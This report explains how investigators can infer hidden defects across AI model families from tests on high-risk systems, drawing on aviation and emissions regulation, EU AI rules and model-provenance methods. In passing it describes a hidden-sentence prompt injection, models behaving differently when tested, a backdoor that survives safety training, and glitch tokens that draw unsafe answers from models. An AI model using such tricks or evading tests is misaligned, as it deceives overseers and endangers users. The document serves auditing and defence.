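# Inferring hidden defects across a family of AI models from tests of its high-risk systems

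## Testing some systems to judge a family

Many of the AI products that companies and public bodies use run on a small number of large trained networks. A program that sorts job applications, a bank's chatbot and a tool that drafts doctors' notes may all share one network, made by a company their users have never dealt with. If the network has a fault, all of them may have it. Nobody can test every product thoroughly, so investigators (regulators, outside auditors or the developers themselves) often start with the products whose failure would do the most harm. They then have to judge the untested products from those results, and whether they can do so depends a good deal on how the products came to resemble each other.

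### From a trained network to a product

A *model* here means a trained network, identified by its *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of each connection inside it. A *system* is the product people use, which consists of a model and its instructions, filters, tools and other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes content.

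Work on a model starts with *pretraining*. Developers feed a network an enormous body of text, often with pictures and sound as well, and adjust its weights as it makes mistakes. One complete pretraining run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it yields a *base model*. In *post-training*, the developer teaches the base model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, partly with worked examples and partly by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. *Fine-tuning* will mean further training of a finished model for a particular use, often by another company. A medical firm might train a general-purpose model on a large collection of radiological images, for instance. (Many researchers also use the word for parts of post-training.)

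Then somebody builds a system around the model by writing standing instructions that describe the job, adding a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs, and connecting tools such as a web browser or a customer database. Often this is a different company from the one that trained the model, and it pays for access to build, for example, a customer service chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that after release, developers generally update models through more fine-tuning or by connecting them to new databases, without repeating all of pretraining. A fault that dates from pretraining can therefore remain after many updates.

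Many products share a few models because developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while building on someone else's model costs far less. The result is a *model family*: a set of models, and the systems that run on them, that share an origin or a component relevant to the defect in question. A *shared component* can be anything that several systems have in common, such as weights, training data, a safety filter or a tokenizer (the part that cuts text into pieces the network can process). The boundary of a family is hard to draw and can change with the defect.

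### Latent defects and failures

The standard definitions of faults and failures in computer engineering come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, and a fault is the known or supposed cause. A fault stays dormant until some input activates it, so the failure can come years later. Most of the faults that remain in large, complex programs need a rare combination of internal conditions and outside requests to activate them, which makes them very hard to reproduce.

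Avižienis and colleagues place the *error*, a wrong state inside the system, between fault and failure. Many errors never cause a failure, because another part of the system catches them or they disappear before anything depends on them. Suppose two AI products share a model that produces the same dangerous answer in both, and one product has a filter that blocks it. Only the product without the filter fails, even though both have the fault.

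A *latent defect* is a fault that is already present but has not yet shown itself in ordinary use or earlier tests. It is easy to confuse with a *failure*, which is one observed instance of unacceptable behaviour and may or may not come from a defect that other systems share. If a shop's chatbot quotes the wrong refund, the cause could be the model or an old price list the shop forgot to replace. It could also be a slip that won't recur, since these systems sometimes give different answers to identical questions.

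A known limitation is different because a buyer can plan around it without having to infer it from tests. For example, developers know that models tend to do worse in languages that are scarce in their training data. But buyers don't always know what developers know. Avižienis and colleagues point out that ready-made components can arrive with both known and unknown faults, and with incomplete or wrong specifications.

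Finally, a company may introduce a fault later by fine-tuning its copy of a model badly or setting up its filter wrongly. Such a fault usually affects only that company, so finding it reveals almost nothing about the rest of the family. But if the model's developer introduces a fault in an update sent to every customer, the fault reaches everyone who installs it. To judge a family, investigators therefore need to know whether a fault is in something the systems share, which matters more than when it was introduced.

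### What "high-risk" measures

A system's *risk rank* is its place in an ordering by expected harm, which combines how likely a failure is with how bad it would be. *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the European Union's AI Act defines risk similarly, as the probability of harm together with its severity. A reader could reasonably conclude that a high-risk system is likely to go wrong.

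In practice, the label depends on what the system is for. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes to high-risk status. One covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the product needs a third-party safety assessment. The other covers listed sensitive uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Neither route requires anyone to test the system or find anything wrong with it. A customer service chatbot, which the Bundesnetzagentur counts among the applications without particular risks, can run on the same model as a hiring tool.

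A system's high-risk label can change even while its software stays the same. The European Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude the sensitive uses. A customer can also turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one by using it for one of the listed purposes.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes the same approach to medical device software. Its 2023 guidance recommends fuller documentation where a software failure or flaw could create a probable risk of death or serious injury. Manufacturers should judge that risk before adding any safeguards, so a well-protected device can fall into the same class as a poorly protected one.

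Testing high-risk systems first is sensible because a defect in a hiring tool does more damage than one in a program that suggests shoes, but a system's risk is a poor guide to whether it has defects. Companies that make high-risk systems may take more care than others, particularly once the AI Act's main duties for such systems begin to apply, in December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. They may also use the model for harder tasks, where more can go wrong. We can't tell which effect is larger without evidence about the particular systems. Choosing systems for a reason such as their risk, rather than at random, is called *targeted testing*, and it changes the statistics of the results.

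### Forty systems on one base model

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains one base model, and 40 systems run on it. Various companies operate these systems with different instructions, tools and filters, and only some have fine-tuned their copies of the model.

Ten of the 40 systems are rated high-risk. They screen job applicants, score borrowers and do similar work. The other 30 answer customers' questions, recommend products or summarise meetings. Investigators have the time and money to test the ten high-risk systems thoroughly, and they test none of the other 30.

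Suppose the investigators are worried about a defect in which a sentence hidden in a document makes a system abandon its operator's instructions. Testing a single system for this can take hundreds or thousands of trial documents, so testing ten systems can involve thousands of trials. At the start, the investigators know that all 40 systems use the same base model, but they don't know whether such a defect would be in the base model.

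If the trick works on the hiring tool, the investigators have found a defect and need to estimate how many of the other systems have it. If it works on none of the ten systems they tested, they need to determine what that rules out for those ten and for the 30 they didn't test.

### When a defect turns up

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues an airworthiness directive when it finds that a product has an unsafe condition and that other products of the same type design are likely to have or develop it (14 CFR 39.5, in the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, 2002). The type design is the approved design that the manufacturer follows for every copy. A directive is a legally enforceable order to inspect, restrict or repair the product, which can be an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance. The UN's civil aviation agency uses the same two conditions in its definition of an airworthiness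 directive, which SKYbrary's *Airworthiness Directive* reproduces.

The requirement about other products means that the FAA needs some reason to believe a defect's cause is common to the type before it can act on sister airplanes. If a mechanic fits one cable the wrong way round, for example, that airplane is unsafe, but the FAA has no reason yet to think that its sister airplanes are.

A recent case shows where such a ground can come from. An Airbus A320 pitched nose-down in flight without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on, the airplane lost a little height, and the rest of the flight was uneventful. Airbus's preliminary assessment pointed to a malfunction in one of the flight-control computers, the elevator aileron computer, as a possible contributing factor. On 28 November 2025 the FAA issued an emergency directive, later published as *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus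 SAS Airplanes* (2026). The FAA estimated that it affected 2,007 airplanes on the US register. About 6,000 were affected worldwide, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*.

One event on one airplane is too small a sample to support statistical conclusions about 2,007 airplanes, so the regulators relied on a shared part. Airbus named a suspect component, and the authorities then worked out which airplanes had it. Only about 550 of the 2,007 had the suspect unit in configurations that might need a new or modified computer. The EASA's *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026), from the European regulator, identifies the unit by version: L104 is affected, and L103+ is an acceptable replacement. According to ch-aviation, the software remedy essentially reversed a recent update. An airplane was worth checking if it belonged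 to the A320 family, but whether it needed the repair depended on the component and its version.

The number of airplanes covered by the order doesn't show how many were defective. The rule sets no figure for "likely", and the regulators acted before anyone had confirmed the cause. In April 2026 EASA still described the computer's malfunction as a possible factor. Acting this early seems right, because waiting could have led to the loss of an airplane, while the work took only a few hours. A decision to act on a whole family can therefore rest on much weaker evidence than a claim that the whole family has the defect.

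According to the eCFR text, a directive still applies to an airplane that its owner has altered. If the alteration interferes with the repair, the owner must ask the FAA to approve another method. The request should include a specific plan for dealing with the unsafe condition, unless the owner can show that the alteration removed it. A similar rule for the 40 systems would put the burden on a company that had fine-tuned its copy to show that the hidden sentence no longer worked.

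The comparison with aviation has a weak point. Airplanes of one type follow one approved design, and their parts have numbers that a regulator can look up, so the regulator can start from a documented likeness. The 40 systems share a base model but no approved design beyond that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public knows little about how companies develop and safeguard most advanced models, so outsiders may struggle to learn even what is inside these systems. AI investigators may therefore have to establish for themselves how alike they are.

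### When no defect turns up

Nothing in the American rule allows the FAA to declare the other airplanes sound because it inspected one and found it sound.

If all ten high-risk systems resist the hidden sentence, the result has several possible explanations. Perhaps none of the 40 has the defect. Or the base model could have it, but the investigators may not have tried the wording that triggers it. The ten systems may have strong filters that caught every bad output, while some of the other 30 have weak filters or none. The defect could also be in a component that none of the ten uses, such as a cheap document reader popular with makers of meeting software.

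How much the passes rule out depends in part on *test sensitivity*, the probability that a test reveals a defect in a system that has it. We can't assume that it is high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release do not reliably predict how a system performs or what risks it poses in real use. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, and a model that behaves better under test can pass despite having the defect.

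One reproducible demonstration is therefore enough to establish that the hiring tool has the defect, whereas passes on well-chosen trials, however many, can only make a defect improbable or put an upper limit on how often it would cause a failure. Ten clean results are evidence that the other 30 systems lack a defect only to the extent that a defect in the 30 would also have been present, and visible, in the ten.

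## What makes several AI systems one family

The 40 systems in the example share a base model by assumption. In a real investigation, someone has to decide which systems belong to the same family before using a result from one as evidence about another. There are at least four ways to define a family: by a shared brand name, descent from the same trained weights, a particular shared component, or similar behavior.

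### Four definitions and four hard cases

A brand name is the easiest of these to check, but it reveals little about what a product contains. Developers often sell a large and a small model under one name. The name doesn't show whether they trained the two separately, in which case neither contains any of the other's weights, or made the small model from the large one. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning the larger Llama 3.1-8B, or cutting parts of the network away, and using what was left as the starting point for the smaller model. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) traced each layer of the smaller model to the layer of the larger one that it came from.

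A family can be defined by descent, where one model descends from another if its training began from all or part of the other's weights. This definition includes a fine-tune that another company sells under its own name, which a definition by brand would miss. Zhu and colleagues confirmed a case of hidden descent by showing that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B.

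EU regulators also rely on descent. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) treats everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, whether the work happens before or after release. Under the AI Act, a provider is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market. A different company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's rough indicator of a significant change is that it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few modifications currently use that much. This threshold determines which company owes the regulator documents, and a model modified beyond it can still have inherited defects.

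Descent is a less clear guide in the case of *distillation*, where a developer trains a student model on the outputs of another model, the teacher. A student can start from its own random weights and copy none of its teacher's, and Zhu and colleagues count such a pair as independent. The Commission, however, lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends. Under its broad wording, a student seems to be part of the same model as its teacher when the teacher's provider does the distilling.

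A definition by shared component can include the student, because the teacher's outputs are part of the student's training data. It can also include two separately trained sizes if they learned from the same text or use the same tokenizer. But someone must first specify the component. Two systems that run the same model behind different safety filters belong to one family if the component is the model, but to two if it is the filter. Developers do offer models this way. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* reports that evaluations of biological risk have largely covered the standard public version. They have covered trusted-access programmes, which can give vetted users a less restricted version, less consistently, even though such programmes may materially change the risk.

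An outsider can apply the last definition, based on behaviour, without knowing anything about a system's internals. But systems that agree on every input tested may differ on others, and a filter or some light fine-tuning can make closely related systems appear unrelated.

The table shows whether each definition puts the members of each hard case in one family.

| Hard case | Brand name | Descent from the same weights | Shared component | Similar behaviour |
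|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sizes under one name, trained separately | Yes | No | Yes for common training data or tokenizer, no for weights | Partly, since the larger one is usually more capable |
| A fine-tune under another company's name | No | Yes | Yes for the inherited weights | Depends on the fine-tuning |
| A student trained on another model's outputs | Only if one company sells both under one name | No for Zhu and colleagues, probably yes for the European Commission if one provider made both | Yes for the teacher's outputs | Often, since imitation is the purpose |
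| One model behind two safety filters | Depends on how the company sells it | Yes | Yes for the model, no for the filter | No, wherever one filter blocks what the other lets through |

### Matching the family to the defect

None of the four definitions is right for every defect. If the weakness to hidden sentences is in the base model's weights, the systems at risk are those descended from those weights, whatever their makers call them. If the defect comes from a batch of bad training text, the family is every model that learned from that text, including a smaller model from a separate pretraining run. If a safety filter fails to recognise dangerous requests in Welsh, the family is every product with that filter, even if rival developers made the underlying models.

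The most useful way to define a family is therefore by a shared component, chosen to match the suspected cause of the defect. Defining a family by descent is the special case in which that component is the weights. Brand names and similar behaviour are still worth recording as clues about which components two systems might share.

A system therefore belongs to several families at once. The hiring tool and the meeting summariser from the example may be closely related for a defect in the base model but unrelated for one in the document reader. A clean test of the hiring tool would then be evidence about whether the summariser has the first defect, but not the second.

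Investigators rarely know at the start where a defect lies, so they may need to define several provisional families for the same trial. For the hidden sentence, they could list the systems that share the base model, those that share a document reader and those that share a filter, then check which list best matches the systems that fail.

### Drawing the boundary after the results

The most serious objection to this approach is that people can choose the family after seeing the results. A developer whose hiring tool has just failed could argue that fine-tuned copies form a small family of their own. After a clean test, the same developer could present all 40 systems as one family and claim the result for every one. Either argument might sound reasonable by itself.

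Honest investigators can make the same mistake. Suppose three of the ten tested systems fail for unrelated reasons, and the investigators have recorded 20 yes-or-no features of each system, such as whether it can browse the web or has a particular document reader. If each feature is present in about half of the systems, the chance that all three failing systems have a given feature is (1/2)³, or 1 in 8. If the features are independent, the chance that all three share at least one of the 20 is 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or about 93%. The investigators would very likely find a shared feature to blame, even though the failures have no common cause.

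The remedy is usually to write down the family's boundary, and the component that justifies it, before testing. Sometimes, though, the cause becomes clear only after a failure. In the A320 case, the authorities learned which version of the flight-control computer mattered after an airplane had pitched down. A boundary drawn after a failure is acceptable if it has support beyond the failures that suggested it. Investigators could replace the suspect component, such as a document reader, in a system that failed and see whether the failure stops, or they could predict which untested systems will fail and then test them.

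It also matters who decides which systems belong to a family. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers make many consequential decisions about safety, including what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. The choice of where to draw a family's boundary would be a good addition to that taxonomy.

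### How US emissions law groups vehicles

Car makers in the United States cannot measure the exhaust of every vehicle they plan to sell, so they must first sort vehicles into *test groups* and then pick a worst-case vehicle from each to test. The eCFR's *Test group determination* (40 CFR 86.1827-01), a rule that dates from 1999, sets the criteria for these groups.

Vehicles in one test group must have the same number and arrangement of cylinders and be subject to the same emission standards. They must also belong to the same durability group, a wider class of vehicles whose emission controls should age in similar ways. Their engine sizes may differ by up to 15% of the largest engine's displacement or 50 cubic inches (about 0.8 litres), whichever is larger. A group whose largest engine is 2 litres can therefore include engines down to about 1.2 litres.

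The rule groups vehicles by features that affect their exhaust emissions, not by brand or model name. Where the usual features don't apply, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the groups by whatever is "most related to their exhaust emission characteristics". For electric vehicles, manufacturers must normally separate groups by battery technology, battery capacity and voltage, and the type and size of the motor. Grouping AI systems by features related to the defect follows the same principle.

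A manufacturer may split a group further if it notifies the EPA in writing in advance. Enlarging one is harder. The manufacturer has to petition for approval, and the petition should contain four things:

- substantial evidence that all vehicles in the larger group will have similar levels of emissions;
- evidence that their components will be equally durable over the vehicles' useful life;
- evidence that the larger group will still produce enough data from vehicles in use, allow proper tracking, and leave liability clear if the agency orders a recall;
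- a statement that every vehicle in the group is certified to the strictest standard that applies to any of them.

The difference in difficulty makes sense because one test covers more vehicles when the group is larger. The advance notice also stops a manufacturer from claiming, after a bad result, that the failing car belonged to a separate group.

A developer who wanted 40 AI systems judged together could face similar demands. It would have to show that the systems respond alike to the kind of attack in question, that they will stay alike as their operators update them, and that someone will collect failure reports and be responsible for repairs. The program that recommends shoes would also have to meet the same standard as the hiring tool, and its maker might object to that. Choosing the features that define a family is harder. Engineers know fairly well which properties of an engine affect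 its exhaust and can measure them, but nobody has an equally reliable list of the properties that affect a language model's weaknesses.

### The EU's rules for comparing models

The nearest equivalent in AI regulation is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a set of voluntary commitments that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter covers the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", meaning risks that could spread widely, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

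The chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues allows one model to have many versions, which may differ in their fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. When a company assesses a model's risk, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced version, the same version with few or no safeguards, and any that people use widely. When the company compares two models, "model" means a single version of each. A company that puts one model behind two different filters would therefore assess both versions together but compare each separately. This seems right, because the company could otherwise compare its best-protected version and claim the result for the rest.

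A company can lighten its duties by comparing a new model with a *safe reference model*. To serve as a reference for a particular risk, a model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The company knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The drafters presume this for a company's own models. They also presume it for another company's model if the first company has everything a full assessment would need, including the weights.
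- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

Under the first condition, a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if it never went through the Code's full assessment, so a series of comparisons may begin with a model that nobody examined to that standard.

The new model counts as *similarly safe or safer* if it meets three conditions. First, the company must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant light benchmarks (quick standardised tests), although the company may disregard a negligible margin of error and small gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk. Third, the company must not know of any difference between the models that could foreseeably make the risk materially worse, or have any other reason to think the risk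 is worse. Where information is missing or measurements are uncertain, the company must allow a sufficiently wide safety margin.

The models don't have to be derived from a common earlier model. A company could use a rival's model as the reference if the rival shared enough information. The drafters rely on similar behaviour and the absence of known differences, and the company has to make the comparison separately for each risk, much as a family has to be defined for a particular defect.

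When a model has this status for a risk, the company no longer has to bring in independent external evaluators for that risk before release or give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the updated reports it would otherwise have to send the AI Office at least every six months for its most capable models.

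If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another reference or to complete everything it had skipped for the new model. Six months is a long time if the reason is a newly discovered fault, because the new model is similar and may have the same fault. Another measure may require the company to act sooner. It lists a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model as a possible ground for updating a model's risk report within a reasonable time. A fault found in a laboratory, without any incident, would fit that description less clearly.

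### What light benchmarks can support

The benchmark condition makes sense for some risks. A model that knows less biology than its predecessor is probably less help to somebody building a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web copy of the Code's text, states the condition in terms of benchmarks for general capabilities and for capabilities specific to the risk. Scores on such benchmarks are reasonable evidence of how capable a model is.

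Benchmark scores are poor evidence about latent defects. Suppose a defect appears on one input in 100,000 and a benchmark has 5,000 questions. Even if the questions resemble ordinary use, the chance that any of them triggers the defect is about 5%. If one does, the score changes by only 0.02 percentage points, which is negligible. Two models can therefore have identical scores even though only one has the defect. A lower score isn't evidence that a model lacks the defect either, because being less capable doesn't make a model harder to fool with a hidden sentence.

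Safety benchmarks have problems too. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi et al., 2025) mapped existing benchmark questions to the Code and found substantial gaps in their coverage. It also cites research in which a model's general ability and size often explained its high scores on safety benchmarks, so those scores were partly another measure of ability.

Contamination makes the comparison even less reliable. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) notes that public test questions can end up in a model's training data, which makes the scores hard to interpret. If the reference model had seen the questions and the new model had not, the new model could score lower despite being more capable. The same could happen if the testers failed to draw out the new model's full abilities, or if the model recognised the test and underperformed. Since a low score counts in the new model's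 favour, these errors make it look safer than it is.

The condition about known differences can't establish whether models share a latent defect, because the company by definition doesn't know about such a defect. A large, unexpected difference in light benchmark scores is a good reason to stop treating two models as one family, but matching scores don't show whether they share a latent defect.

### Checking descent when nobody discloses it

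The simplest way to learn where a model came from is to ask its developer, and some regulators can require an answer. Martino Lena notes that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by demanding documents and running its own evaluations. Investigators who lack such powers or doubt the developer's answer can test directly whether one model descends from another.

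Zhu and colleagues' method relies on the order of the small units in a network's layers. Each layer contains thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary, since shuffling them together with their connections does not change the network's outputs. The order depends on the random numbers from which training started, so two models with separate starts would not be expected to have similar units in the same positions. Fine-tuning preserves the order because it adjusts the units without moving them.

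One test pairs each unit of one model with the unit it most resembles in the other, then measures how closely the pairing follows the original order. If thousands of units pair with the unit in the same position, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close between models that started independently. A simpler version shuffles one model's units many times and checks whether the unshuffled model resembles the other more closely than the shuffled copies do. With T shuffles, its p-value can't fall below about 1/(T + 1), which is 0.01 for 99 shuffles.

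Zhu and colleagues tried the method on 21 models with the same architecture, of which 12 were fine-tunes of Llama 2 and nine had independent origins. The tests identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of the fine-tunes, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (pieces of text), equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training. A modification of that relative size would exceed the Commission's one-third threshold, but the tests still clearly showed that Llemma descended from Llama 2.

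A company could defeat this test and hide a model's origin by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that lines up the units first. It also works across different architectures and can find individual shared parts, such as the layers that StripedHyena-7B and Mistral-7B have in common. Its output is no longer an exact p-value, but it behaved like one on 141 independent pairs. The output was close to zero for every related pair they tried, even after they had retrained whole layers from scratch.

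Both tests need the weights of both models, which the operator of a commercial chatbot will seldom hand over. Newer methods need only the suspect's replies, and some researchers look for a pretraining run's signature in the failures of the models that came from it. In *Stemma* (2026), the tester has the source model's probabilities for each next piece of text but sees only the suspect's written answers. This would suit investigators who have the developer's cooperation and want to know which products run on its model. *Stemma* counts two systems as related if their underlying models are identical or one derives from the other, even if deployment settings such as the filter differ. The method assumes that nobody has altered the suspect to detect or block the test questions.

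Weak traces of descent are easy to miss. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that tests whether a suspected parent can be ruled out by comparing it with ten unrelated control models. Using only outputs, the method performed about as well as tests that use the models' internals. It compares all the candidates with each other, which helps it identify true relatives when the differences are small. A competing approach had more trouble distinguishing faint signals from the control models and, in one case, found 89% of the true relationships. At that rate, investigators checking 40 true descendants would miss about four.

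*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact tests of whether a suspect model is independent of an original model, without access to the suspect's weights. The tester must have the original model's training data, which developers may refuse to disclose because of copyright claims or competition. The tests also require either a great deal of text from the suspect or the retraining of several models.

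Zhu and colleagues treat two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if both learned from the same data. Their tests can show that a model did not inherit another's weights, but they would still classify a student model as independent of a faulty teacher whose answers it had learned from, whatever defects it had picked up.

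## How a shared component carries a defect

The weakness to hidden sentences could come from the weights that the hiring tool and the meeting summariser both inherited, the tokenizer, the training text or the outputs of a teacher model. It could also come from a filter, a set of instructions or a tool that several companies happen to use. A repair that fixes one of these may not fix another.

### Weights that survive fine-tuning

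A company that fine-tunes a model usually has far less data than the original developer, so the extra training has little effect on weights that don't matter for the new task. *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, 59 of them birds. A developer who fine-tunes it to recognise 200 kinds of bird keeps most of the old weights, including many that have nothing to do with birds. A doctored image that fooled the original is therefore likely to fool the bird classifier too.

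Early measurements of this effect came mostly from image networks and vary a good deal. Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, cite a 2022 study in which fine-tuned models inherited about half of the weaknesses to doctored inputs and planted triggers. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, used full access to an original vision model to prepare images that fooled its fine-tuned versions more than 90% of the time, on average, across ten datasets. The gap is probably due in part to Zheng and colleagues tailoring each image to the layers most likely to pass the weakness on. They also found that fine-tuning methods that leave most weights frozen made the new models more vulnerable than retraining all the weights did.

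There is similar evidence for language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which a model that had learned to insert exploitable bugs in response to a trigger kept doing so after safety training.

A filter can block a defect's symptoms in a system built from faulty weights, but removing the defect requires changing the weights. Qi and colleagues tried deleting every weight that the new task didn't need. The resulting image models kept about 10% of the original weights and inherited 57% fewer defects on average, while classifying slightly more accurately. But a hiring tool needs far more of its base model's abilities than a bird classifier does, so its maker would be able to delete fewer of its weights.

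### Tokens that the training text hardly contains

The tokenizer offers an unusually clear case, because investigators can predict the defect from the weights and then confirm it with a few prompts.

A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, often 100,000 or more. Developers usually build it separately from the model, using a smaller and sometimes different collection of text. The standard method, *byte-pair encoding*, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces that often occur together. A string repeated many times in one document can therefore get its own token. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced some of the tokens of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, to single files, including a list of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect. If such a file is missing from the model's training text, the token stays in the vocabulary but the model never learns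 how to use it. Land and Bartolo call these tokens *under-trained*, and others call them *glitch tokens*. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp". An under-trained token in the input can make a model produce garbled text or answer a question the user didn't ask.

Each token has an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network. Training adjusts a token's embedding when the token occurs in the input. Many developers also use *weight decay*, which pulls weights slightly towards zero at every training step. The embedding of a token that never occurs therefore shrinks towards zero or stays at its small starting value. Investigators can find such tokens by measuring the length of every embedding.

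Some models use the same embeddings for reading tokens and for predicting them, and those need a different measure. An unused token is never the right prediction, so training pushes all unused tokens in much the same direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens they know to be unused, which gives a reference vector u. For a token with embedding e, they calculate the cosine distance:

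1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

A distance near zero means that e points the same way as u, which makes the token suspect. Land and Bartolo then take the 2% of the vocabulary with the smallest distances and prompt the model to repeat each token. Their prompts make an ordinary token very likely to appear, and they count a suspect token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% for every prompt.

Researchers could check the method on OLMo v1.7 because its training data is public. Each token's embedding closely tracked how often the token occurred in training. Prompting the model with all 49,575 testable tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained, and the method's shortlist of 993 contained 175 of them. Testing only the shortlist would find 92% of the under-trained tokens with 2% of the prompts.

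Models with the same tokenizer did not have the same number of faulty tokens. These are Land and Bartolo's counts for two widely reused tokenizers (their main results give OLMo 178 confirmed tokens rather than 175):

| Tokenizer | Model | Suspects tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 999 | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 993 | 10 |
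| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 993 | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 993 | 178 |

The developers of GPT-NeoX built its tokenizer from the same collection of text that they used to train the model, so almost every token appeared often enough for the model to learn it. OLMo's developers reused the tokenizer but trained their model on different text. The token "SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed fault in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, for which OpenAI built the tokenizer. The defect is thus a mismatch between the tokenizer and the training text. Investigators can use a shared tokenizer to list tokens that may be faulty, but they need to know about the training text, or run the prompts, to tell which ones are faulty in a particular model.

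The 40 systems in the example share both the tokenizer and the trained embeddings, so a token that is faulty in one is probably faulty in nearly all of them. Fine-tuning would repair the token only if it appeared in the new text. Even much heavier training may not help. Rakuten 7B, a Japanese-language model made by further pretraining Mistral 7B, still had some of the same under-trained tokens.

The list of suspect tokens is useful even when a model's weights are secret. OpenAI publishes the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and several open models use versions of it. Land and Bartolo tried faulty tokens from the open models on OpenAI's models, and every one older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. Replacing the tokenizer stops later models from inheriting these faulty tokens. Some suspect tokens from the tokenizer of Anthropic's Claude 2 caused trouble in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude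 3, which seems to have a different tokenizer. A new tokenizer can still have faulty tokens of its own, as GPT-4o's did.

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) describes another early method, a tool that searches the clusters that glitch tokens tend to form in embedding space. In the best case, more than 99% of the tokens it flagged were real glitch tokens, but on average it found only 63% of all glitch tokens.

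Users still report glitch tokens, including in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, according to *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026). Tang, Qi and colleagues tested the whole vocabulary of ten open models and counted a token as a glitch if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By that standard, 12% to 20% of each vocabulary was faulty. Land and Bartolo's figures are much lower, typically 0.1% to 1%, because they counted only severe failures to repeat a token. The newer counts also differ between models that share a vocabulary. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has 22,026 glitch tokens, and the 70-billion-parameter version has 15,878.

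Some of these faults affect ordinary use. A model given the string "fortawesome" described a game about building forts, but it correctly described a library of icons when the string had a space in the middle. Tang, Qi and colleagues also put glitch tokens into harmful requests, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of those requests.

Their remedy replaces each glitch token with ordinary tokens that spell the same text, without changing the model. It repaired 85% of the glitches on average, damaged no normal tokens and cut the unsafe answers to 6.1%. Removing the glitch tokens from the tokenizer works badly, because the tokenizer builds longer, normal tokens from them. Without "rastructure", for example, Qwen's tokenizer can't form "Infrastructure" in the usual way. The replacement list works for only one tokenizer and one set of weights, so a company that fine-tunes its copy has to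 build a new list. Building one took about two hours or less on eight specialised chips for the models tested.

### Training data with faults in it

Models that share no weights can still learn the same defects from the same web pages. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine leading models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable to attack, and the models made broadly the same mistakes, which Ghanem attributes to insecure code in public training data. These results don't show how often related models fail on exactly the same inputs.

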